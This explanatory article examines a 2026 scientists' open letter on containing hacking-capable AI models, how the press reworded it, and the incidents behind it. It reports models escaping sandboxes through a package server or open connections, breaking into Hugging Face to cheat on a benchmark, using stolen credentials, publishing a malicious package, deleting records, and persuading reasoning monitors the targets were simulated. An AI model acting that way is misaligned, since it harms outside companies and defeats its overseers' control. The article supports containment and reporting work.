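# The October 2026 scientists' letter on AI containment and the case against relying on voluntary commitments

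## What does a reader need to know before reading the letter?

On 13 October 2026, 420 scientists from 34 countries published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). It concerns AI models that can break into computer systems, and the measures used to contain them while companies build, test and use them. In the three months before, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that one of their models had gone beyond a test and got into someone else's computers. The signatories want companies to keep such models off the internet by default, an international body to set standards, and compulsory reporting when containment fails. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) described them as arguing that voluntary industry commitments were not enough. Six companies had signed such commitments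 at the White House two weeks earlier, and the dispute is mainly about how far they can be relied on.

The best-known signatories are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun. LeCun did not sign. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio is the founder and scientific advisor of the Mila institute in Quebec (The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026). He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), a government-commissioned review of the evidence.

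### Frontier developers and their hacking tests

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The relevant American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Nvidia, which signed the White House document alongside them, is mainly a chip company. The developers' current models can work as agents. The model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command, for hours or days if needed. A model that can run commands on one machine can look for a way into another, just as a person could.

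A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little or no human help. Some weaknesses are simple, such as a guessable password. Others are "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

Developers measure this ability before they release a model so they can decide which safeguards it needs. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which human security specialists also use for training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tester gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model played an employee of a made-up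 company attacking that company's internal systems.

Anthropic started in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges. As its models improved, it moved to harder tests, including two that measure whether a model can find new vulnerabilities. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym when its models escaped in July. Willison (2026) dates the paper that introduced ExploitGym to 11 May 2026. The paper's subtitle is a question about whether AI agents can turn security vulnerabilities into real attacks.

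These tests are risky partly because the developer switches safeguards off. Developers normally protect a publicly released model with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and also train the model to refuse many of those requests. When a model refuses, the tester learns nothing about its ability. So OpenAI (2026) ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers, on models with "reduced cyber refusals", to estimate the most the models could do. Anthropic likewise ran its tests without the usual classifiers and monitoring, although the models in its three incidents had kept their safety training.

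Realism adds to the risk. A test that looks fake measures little, so designers fill the simulated network with lifelike detail. As Anthropic points out, a model that meets a realistic-looking target then has no clear sign that the target lies outside the simulation. The tester is running a capable model with most of its safeguards off, under instructions to break into something, in surroundings built to resemble the real world. Anthropic says that running models this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

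A second company is often involved. Irregular, a start-up that runs security tests for AI developers, ran the tests in the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed. Containment then depends on both companies having the same understanding of which machines connect to what.

### Containment, and how it differs from alignment

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a model can run without reaching outside systems. In practice, it is a real or simulated machine with its network connections cut or limited. Containment is a broader term for all the technical and procedural measures that keep a model's actions inside a permitted environment, including the sandbox, checking every connection before a test, and having a person or program monitor the logs during the test.

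Airgapping is the strictest of these measures. The signatories define it as disconnecting a system from the internet, though security engineers often use the word for a machine with no link to any outside network. A sandbox need not be airgapped. OpenAI's test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but it let them install software packages through an internal server that fetched copies from public registries. That server had a limited connection to the outside, and the models found a zero-day vulnerability in it.

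A containment failure is an event in which a model acts outside the environment its operators meant it to stay in, regardless of who is to blame. The term covers both OpenAI's case, in which the models broke through a barrier, and Anthropic's, in which a misconfiguration gave the model internet access despite a prompt stating that it had none.

Alignment means making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. It is like training a dog to stay in the front garden even when the gate is wide open. Containment is like building a fence, which keeps an untrained dog in even if it tries to leave.

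The dog's training and the fence can each fail while the other holds. A trained dog may bolt the first time a fox runs past if nobody trained it around foxes. A fence works on any dog, whatever its temper, until one finds a loose board. Less obviously, an obedient dog may trot next door because its owner wrongly told it that everything in sight was garden.

Anthropic's account of its own incidents comes close to that last case. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, and they treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise. The company therefore judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. It also conceded that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp, and one of its models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real. OpenAI attributed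 more of its own incident to its models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says both that the models circumvented the controls isolating them and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

The scientists do not choose between these two readings, since they hold that better alignment and stronger sandboxes are both necessary. They also argue that how much freedom a containment system should allow a model depends on how well anyone can predict what the model will do with it, an ability they describe as "currently limited". While that is so, their reasoning favors tight restrictions, such as airgapping cyber-capable models by default, which can be loosened later.

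### Four kinds of obligation

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company that no authority can compel it to keep or punish it for breaking. For example, a frontier developer might promise to test cyber-capable models only on machines disconnected from the internet. The same wording could also appear in a contract, a law or a licence, and how far others can rely on it depends on which of these forms it takes.

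| Form | Source of the duty | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company's own declaration | Whomever the company lets in, on terms it accepts | Criticism, and perhaps the loss of customers, staff or political goodwill |
| Contract | A bargain with another party | The other party, as far as the contract gives it a right to inspect | The other party can end the deal or sue |
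| Law | A legislature | A regulator or prosecutor, with whatever powers the law grants | Fines, court orders, in some cases prosecution |
| Licence condition | An authority's permission to carry on the activity | The licensing authority, usually by inspection | Suspension or loss of the permission, after which the company must stop |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six companies signed on 29 September 2026, belongs in the first row. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. But the one-page accord does provide for outside evaluators and for oversight by independent board members. A voluntary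 commitment can therefore include outside checks, but it gives no one the power to require them or to act on their findings.

Contracts can be enforced in court, but mostly by the people who sign them. A developer could require its testing firm to use only disconnected machines, and could sue if the firm did not. A business whose server a model breaks into has signed nothing, and usually cannot enforce the agreement. Contracts therefore suit containment poorly, because strangers bear much of the harm. A document's title also doesn't settle what kind of commitment it is. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements under which a US government centre evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Such an agreement is a contract only if one side could take the other to court over it.

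A law binds companies that never agreed to it. The European Union has the AI Act. Days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* listed two bills that members of the US Congress introduced over the summer. The Frontier Act would allow the government to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down their systems.

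Licensing differs from ordinary law mainly in its timing. Drivers are punished for speeding after they do it, but they have to show that they can drive before they get a licence, which a court can later take away. The Frontier Act would let the government order a stop, which is something like the court's power to take away a licence, but it wouldn't require permission at the start. None of the scientists' three recommendations is to require licences.

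The first row of the table is not clear-cut. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertises a safeguard it does not have may face a legal penalty. But the penalty would be for the deception, and the developer could still publicly withdraw the promise at any time.

Three more terms recur in arguments about who should do the checking. Independent oversight is checking by a body that the developer does not control and whose findings the developer cannot suppress. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a developer, on terms agreed with that developer. Whether an embedded assessor provides independent oversight depends on who decides what gets published. An incident registry is a record of containment failures kept by a body outside the companies.

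### Timeline, July to October 2026

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the dates of most of the disclosures. The public often learned of an incident long after it happened. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal fourteen weeks before the prime minister announced it, and Google confirmed in September what its model had done in May.

- 16 July: Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reports an unusually automated attack on its systems; according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, it went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.
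- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its own models carried out the attack during a test.
- 28 July: More than a thousand employees of frontier developers publish "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing of automated AI development possible.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses that its models broke into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April.
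- 3 August: Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration has completed a voluntary framework for developers' dealings with the government over powerful models.
- 5 August: Meta discloses that one of its models reached the internet during a test and hacked another company.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes a fuller account of the Hugging Face incident; Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, cover the outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, published the same week.
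- 16 September: OpenAI discloses six more incidents, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.
- 18 September: Google confirms, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May.
- 24 September: Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says that an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June.
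- 25 September: OpenAI says that its agents interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, and that it has found no evidence of a compromise.
- 26 September: OpenAI announces a pause in training its most advanced models, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links to a separate escape on 20 September.
- 28 September: OpenAI delays the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raise safety concerns.
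- 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the Accord at the White House.
- 9 October: Anthropic discloses that a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website in July.
- 11 October: The Trump administration lifts its block on US developers giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing.
- 13 October: The 420 scientists publish their letter.

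## What does the letter say, and does it say that voluntary commitments are insufficient?

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* consists of two paragraphs and three recommendations, totaling fewer than 400 words. It does not say that voluntary commitments are insufficient. That claim comes from news agencies' paraphrases. The scientists don't use the word "voluntary" or the phrase "independent oversight", and they don't mention the Accord that six companies had signed at the White House in September. The claim is a fair inference from their call for compulsory reporting of containment failures, but it describes the rest of the letter poorly. On airgapping, their most urgent request, they only ask the companies to act.

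### Two readings of the incidents

The scientists open with one sentence about the summer's events. They write that "multiple organizations", which they do not name, had disclosed that their models got out of "insufficiently sandboxed environments" and compromised outsiders' systems. They use the word "bypassed" for getting out, which fits OpenAI's incident better than Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

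They then describe two views of the incidents. On the alignment view, the incidents are evidence of how much it matters that models behave predictably. On the security view, they are "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes and procedures would have prevented.

The two views imply different fixes. Better alignment depends on unfinished research, but a competent team already knows the security precautions, and the developers could have taken them the week before.

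The harshest word in the letter is "irresponsible," but the scientists write only that the incidents "can also be seen as" an irresponsible lapse. An Agence France-Presse (AFP) report, published as Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), kept that wording but added that, for the signatories, more robust procedures could have prevented the incidents. This addition presents one of the letter's two views of the incidents as the scientists' own finding.

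The signatories want both remedies, so they do not have to settle how much blame each view deserves, and people who disagree about that could sign the same text. Even LeCun, who did not sign, comes close to agreeing with half of the letter. Reuters reported his view that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks, and the signatories do not mention existential risk.

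They also use "alignment" in a narrow sense. They want it to bring "more predictable model behavior", meaning that the people running a model can tell in advance what it will do. They leave aside larger questions often associated with the word, such as whose values a model should have.

The scientists end the first paragraph by warning that, without immediate changes in how companies develop and deploy AI, such incidents will continue and future ones will be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure". Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot easily do without, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals.

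The warning forecasts more incidents and greater damage, both with "will" rather than "may". The summer's record supports the forecast of more incidents, since disclosures continued through September. The scientists give no evidence, figures or dates for the forecast of greater damage. The word "exposed" presumably reflects their reasoning. A lot of infrastructure runs on old software that anyone can reach from the internet, and a model that breaks into a company during a test could break into a waterworks the same way. This is plausible, but the damage would also depend on how well operators protect these systems in the meantime, which the scientists do not discuss.

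### The balance for internet-connected models

Airgapping is for cyber-capable models, but in the letter's second paragraph the scientists also propose a principle for "all internet-connected AI models", a much larger group that includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web. They want to balance the range of actions a containment system permits against people's ability to predict that those actions will not cause a security failure.

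Suppose a company wants a model to fix bugs in its software. On a disconnected machine, the model can edit files and run tests, and the company doesn't need to predict its behaviour very precisely, because nothing it does can reach anyone else's computer. Letting the model download software packages makes it more useful but also opens a channel to the outside, so the company has to be confident about what the model will do with that channel. OpenAI's models got out through a channel of this kind. With unrestricted web access, the model could look up any documentation, but it could also attack any server it could find, and the company would have to predict its behaviour across an enormous range of situations.

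The principle is to widen the model's permissions only as far as the predictions are reliable. Filtering its traffic is only of limited help, because a request that exploits a flaw in a web server can look much like one that fetches a web page.

This also best explains why the scientists want both remedies. Better alignment makes a model more predictable, so its operator can safely let it do more, while a stronger sandbox reduces how much the operator has to predict. The scientists give "misaligned goals" as only one example of why a prediction might fail. A false briefing, as in Anthropic's tests, can also make a prediction fail.

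The principle is incomplete as a guide to action because the scientists do not say how to measure predictability, how much is enough, or who should decide. They admit that finding the balance is "a significant challenge" and say that it will take collaboration between AI and security researchers. Who decides matters for voluntary commitments because a developer that sets the balance by itself is relying on its own estimate of its own model, and the scientists say that nobody can currently make such estimates well.

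They expect some of these judgements to be wrong. They argue for sharing information about containment failures because people should learn from "future mistakes" in which a company gets the balance wrong and an incident follows.

### The three recommendations, and whom they bind

The first recommendation is about containment, the second about an international body and the third about reporting. The table splits them into five requests and quotes the scientists' key wording.

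| Request | Operative words | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Contain cyber-capable models, with airgapping as the starting point | "should immediately adopt"; "initially default to" | Organisations that develop, deploy or test them |
| Create an international body to standardise good practice | "establish" | Nobody named |
| Keep a record of containment failures | "should also be mandated" | The new body |
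| Report containment failures to the body | "must be reported" | By implication, the organisation that had the failure |
| Publish them | "eventually made public" | Nobody named, presumably the body |

The scientists want containment to apply to frontier developers, to testing firms such as Irregular, and to customers who run a cyber-capable model for their own purposes. They ask for "high-assurance" systems. Engineers use this term when they have strong evidence that a system meets its specification, beyond the fact that it has not failed yet. But the scientists don't set a threshold for "cyber-capable" or explain what airgapping would mean for a deployed model that people normally reach over the internet.

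The words "initially" and "default" limit the request. An organisation can depart from a default if it has a good reason, and "initially" makes the arrangement temporary, though without an end date.

The recommendation includes no regulator or penalty, so a company that follows it does so by choice. This could mean that the scientists still trust the companies to some extent. A more practical explanation is that a company can disconnect a test machine today, while a law takes months and an international body probably takes years. Either way, the scientists' most urgent request relies on voluntary action, so it would be wrong to say that they reject voluntary action.

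The letter does not specify who should "establish" the international body. It calls for this to be done "in consultation with governments" and a wide range of experts, which leaves open whether governments would found the body or only advise. The body would standardise practices that, "unlike airgapping", give a model more access to the outside, such as an internet connection. Companies would therefore airgap their models by default now, and the body would work out how they can safely reconnect them.

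"Mandated" here means that whoever creates this body should give it the job of recording and tracking failures. The duty falls on the body rather than on the companies. The scientists do not give the body power to inspect or fine companies or stop their tests, and they do not require it to be independent of the companies.

The letter introduces a requirement on companies when it turns to reporting. It says that security incidents involving a containment failure "must be reported", its only use of "must". The scientists give two reasons, learning and accountability, and accountability is the better argument for making reporting mandatory. Companies can learn quite well from voluntary reports. American pilots, for example, send confidential accounts of their own mistakes to a NASA-run programme, and airlines learn from them. But voluntary reporting is a poor way to hold companies accountable,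 because the company with the most to hide is the most likely to stay silent. Google confirmed what its model had done in May only after a newspaper asked about it in September.

This wording is the strongest evidence in the letter that the scientists consider voluntary commitments insufficient. However, they do not say who would compel a company that kept quiet to report, how soon it would have to do so, or what would happen if it did not. People also use "must" in open letters to express urgency, without having a law in mind, but the mention of accountability makes it more likely that the scientists mean a real duty.

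"Eventually" is also vague. Without a deadline, a body could keep a report confidential for years and still comply. The scientists may have had in mind the common practice among security researchers, who report a flaw privately and publish it after the owner has had time to fix it.

### What the press added

Reuters wrote that the researchers wanted advanced models to be "subject to independent oversight" and argued that "voluntary industry commitments were not enough to address the risks". It presented both points as part of the open letter. Reuters also described organisations adopting containment standards "while governments work towards a more formal oversight regime". The letter mentions governments only as parties to consult about the new body.

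Reuters's phrase about voluntary commitments is a defensible summary of the demand for compulsory reporting. Its phrase about independent oversight partly fits the international body that would record failures. That body would provide a kind of oversight, though its independence would depend on who ran it and paid for it. But Reuters applied both phrases to the whole package, including the airgapping that the scientists ask companies to adopt voluntarily.

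The Austria Press Agency went further in News.at's *Forscher fordern strengere Regulierung von KI-Modellen* (2026), reporting that the experts wanted an independent review of new models for possible risks, that organisations should be obliged to carry out the containment measures at once, and that voluntary pledges like those President Trump had agreed with technology companies were not enough. None of this is in the letter. The scientists discuss how to contain models but do not ask for a general risk review of new ones. They write that organisations "should immediately adopt" the measures, which the agency turned into what sounds like a legal duty.

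Neither agency quotes a signatory making the argument, so its origin is unclear. Journalists may have worked from an earlier draft or a press note. The differing signatory counts suggest that the agencies saw the same document at different stages. On the day of publication, AFP counted about 225 scientists from 21 countries, the Austrian agency about 300 from 27, and Reuters about 400 from 34. AFP and Reuters also both limited the publicity to "significant" incidents, a restriction that is not in the published text.

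But AFP had the lowest count, so it may have seen the earliest version, and Noovo Info's copy of its report attributes no argument about voluntary commitments to the letter. The report does mention the companies' non-binding code of conduct, but as AFP's own background. A reporter at one of the other agencies could just as likely have compared the letter with the Accord and drawn the obvious conclusion that voluntary commitments are insufficient.

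Other outlets then made the attribution firmer. Reuters had explained as background that the companies' commitments had no formal enforcement mechanism. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026), in Pakistan's The News International, closely followed the Reuters report but said that the letter itself "referred to" those commitments. The summary line of *400 KI-Forscher fordern strenge Regulierung* (2026), in the Austrian tabloid Heute, attributed the warning to Hinton and Bengio personally.

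Reports that stayed close to the text do not contain the argument that voluntary commitments are insufficient. The Canadian Press quoted the letter at length and did not attribute any view of voluntary commitments to its authors. Neither did Europa Press' *Más de 400 científicos de todo el mundo piden medidas más robustas* (2026), which was unusual in explaining the balance between permitted actions and prediction, or Punto Informatico's *Oltre 400 scienziati chiedono la supervisione dell'AI*, which translated the three recommendations almost word for word. However, Punto Informatico mistranslated "eventually made public" using *eventualmente*, which means "possibly" in Italian, and so made publication sound optional.

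News reports also changed the other recommendations. The headline of the news agency dpa-AFX's report, *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026), continued "Until They Are Proven Safe". *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (Landymore, 2026), a Futurism article, included the same condition in its body. The scientists did not ask for proof of safety. Such a requirement could keep models offline indefinitely, since nobody knows how to prove that a model will never cause a security failure. The scientists instead plan for models that are connected to the internet, with containment standards that take into account how imperfectly people can predict the models' behaviour.

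Both headlines also dropped the restriction to cyber-capable models. So did the French developers' site Developpez.com, in a headline that began *Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques* and claimed that the scientists were demanding the immediate disconnection of "les modèles", without qualification. For internet-connected models in general, the scientists ask for the balance described above, a much milder request. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, kept the restriction, writing that the signatories want "hacking-capable models cut off from the internet by default".

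The word "enforce" similarly appeared in the headline of the Reuters report on bdnews24, a Bangladeshi news site, but the report itself described a body that would "oversee" standards. The Canadian technology site BetaKit called the body a "regulator" in the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), then accurately described its tasks as standardising practices and tracking failures. A regulator normally has powers over the companies it supervises. The scientists did not ask for such powers, though they may well want the body to have some.

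### Who signed, and how the letter came about

The letter's website lists 420 signatories with their institutions. Punto Informatico counted 415 the day after publication and described almost all of them as university teachers, including 12 Italians. Europa Press found seven signatories from institutions in Spain, and BetaKit found nearly 70 Canadians, about a sixth of the total.

Many of the signatories work in computer security, and their opinions on sandboxes carry at least as much weight as those of Hinton and Bengio, who drew the headlines. They include Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford; Herbert Bos of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, who studies attacks on operating systems and hardware; and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon, who studies how people use and misuse security tools. Other signatories include Ron Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab in Toronto, which investigates spyware,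 and Haixin Duan, a network security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The AI researchers include Yejin Choi of Stanford, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, Yarin Gal of Oxford and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia. AFP also named Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Some signatories work in both fields, including Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, who studies ways to attack machine-learning systems.

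A few signatories also advise governments. The Canadian Press reported that Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis co-lead the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University had recently joined Prime Minister Mark Carney's AI advisory council. They signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit the Canadian government.

Hinton and Bengio have signed broader appeals before, as BetaKit noted, including a warning about human extinction and a call to ban the development of superintelligence. This letter is much narrower, and its signatories do not ask for a ban or a pause. A security researcher who doubts that AI threatens humanity could sign it.

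David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto and one of the signatories, told BetaKit that he and his colleagues were concerned about models breaking containment during tests, and that they drafted the letter "after talking with people across both the AI and security communities". The text supports his account, since it gives each community its own diagnosis and remedy, then asks them to work together on the balance between the two. Lie's published remarks do not mention voluntary commitments. The drafters may have left the subject out of the letter because their colleagues disagreed about it, or because they were writing about sandboxes and it did not come up. In either case, the 420 signatures show support for the letter's requests on containment and reporting, but they do not show that the signatories oppose the Accord.

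## What went wrong in the incidents that prompted the letter?

The "multiple organizations" in the scientists' opening sentence are almost certainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier the company thought was secure, while the other companies' models got out through an internet connection that should not have been there. As far as the companies' accounts show, no developer noticed a break-in until it was over.

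### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Most of the trouble in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests in July came from a research model that the company never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Each agent (one running copy of a model) was supposed to work alone in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was the package server.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. Agents stuck on those 198 left each other messages on the package server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were from that group. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't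 check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI says in its technical report that between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials for its production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Others used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other online services. The agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data.

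Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion first and stopped it, and the company disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July. It connected this to Hugging Face the next day, told the company, and published its first account on 21 July.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents, as its technical report shows. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package server. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server, and a day later responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about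 and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

In a blog post on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some of these warnings "should have triggered an earlier response", but in a technical report published the same day it wrote that they "could have". "Should" is more accurate because, although the company says its leaders had not grasped what the messages between agents meant, the responders already knew on 27 June which run was responsible and roughly what it was doing.

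OpenAI also had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the programs using what it learned from the incident.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. But he also said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. That position suits Hugging Face's business of hosting open models, but it also fits the facts, since OpenAI had not disclosed weeks of warnings.

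The victim, Hugging Face, also published a detailed technical timeline on 28 July, four weeks before OpenAI's report. Fortune (2026) had reported on 24 July that executives across the industry were pressing OpenAI for details, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. The main lesson of Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, was that ordinary weaknesses do defenders more harm when the attacker works at machine speed. By September, Hugging Face had added a note to its security page telling AI agents where to find a related test and that there was "no need to hack us".

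Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company's largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes, and it now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June.

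### Anthropic's models and four sets of victims

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April, and it disclosed them publicly on 30 July. All three happened in Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises, where a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left an internet connection open.

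In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model took and used that company's credentials. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

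None of the victims had reported an incident before Anthropic notified them and Irregular on 27 July. The two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not detected anything. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months. It added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

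The true delay was longer, because one break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In August, while gathering records for the research group METR, Anthropic found this fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records, so it searched again through about 481 million records and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found nothing else as serious.

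Anthropic's first account was also too lenient on its models. In July, it wrote that the Opus 4.7 runs had obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a longer assessment published after August, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also withdrew its judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It had based that judgement on the models' written reasoning, in which they kept calling the real internet a simulation. The company now says it put too much weight on the models' own account of their beliefs.

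Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment. Researchers edited the evidence available to the models and restarted them from points partway through the incidents. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, stronger signs that the internet was real should have stopped the attack. They mostly did not: the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whichever way let it continue.

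The experiment also weakened July's most reassuring finding, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. That model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped by luck. Opus 4.7 failed differently, recognising that the company was real but assuming it was a permitted target. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

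Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline, as intended. This is compatible with the new findings, because the open connection made the incidents possible and the models' own behaviour determined how much damage they did. People still disagree about whether such incidents are merely engineering failures.

Anthropic announced its main changes on 31 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused cyber tests and some higher-risk training, then added a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. Their tests should have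 no internet access by default, and they should verify this before each evaluation. The scientists asked the whole industry for something similar six weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

Some of the new safeguards would also have failed. When Anthropic tested the monitors that read its models' reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted that reasoning. The monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

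### Meta's and Google's models

Much less is public about Meta's incident. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported for The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the breach on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributed the incident to a configuration error and contrasted it with OpenAI's.

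Meta did not name the victim, and SiliconANGLE reported that it was unclear whether the model had reached any internal data. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR, called the company's statement "very brief and vague". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Two days after the confirmation, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask about matters the statement had left open, including Meta's sandboxing, how quickly it could detect unusual behaviour, and how it decides to weaken safeguards for a test.

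Google's three incidents happened in May, also during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the fictional target shared its name with a real company and that the machine had unintended internet access. Gemini got into the systems of three companies using basic techniques. Google says the model stopped in each case once it determined that the company was real. It reportedly retrieved no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

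Google learned of the hacks at the end of July and decided that they did not need public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them publicly seven weeks later, on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said that her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with the testing firm on changes to the firm's processes, but she did not mention any changes to Google's own.

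### What the incidents share, and where they differ

The table covers the main incident or group of incidents at each developer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of event | 8–19 July 2026, with earlier activity from May | January to July 2026 | Not clear; before 5 August 2026 | May 2026 |
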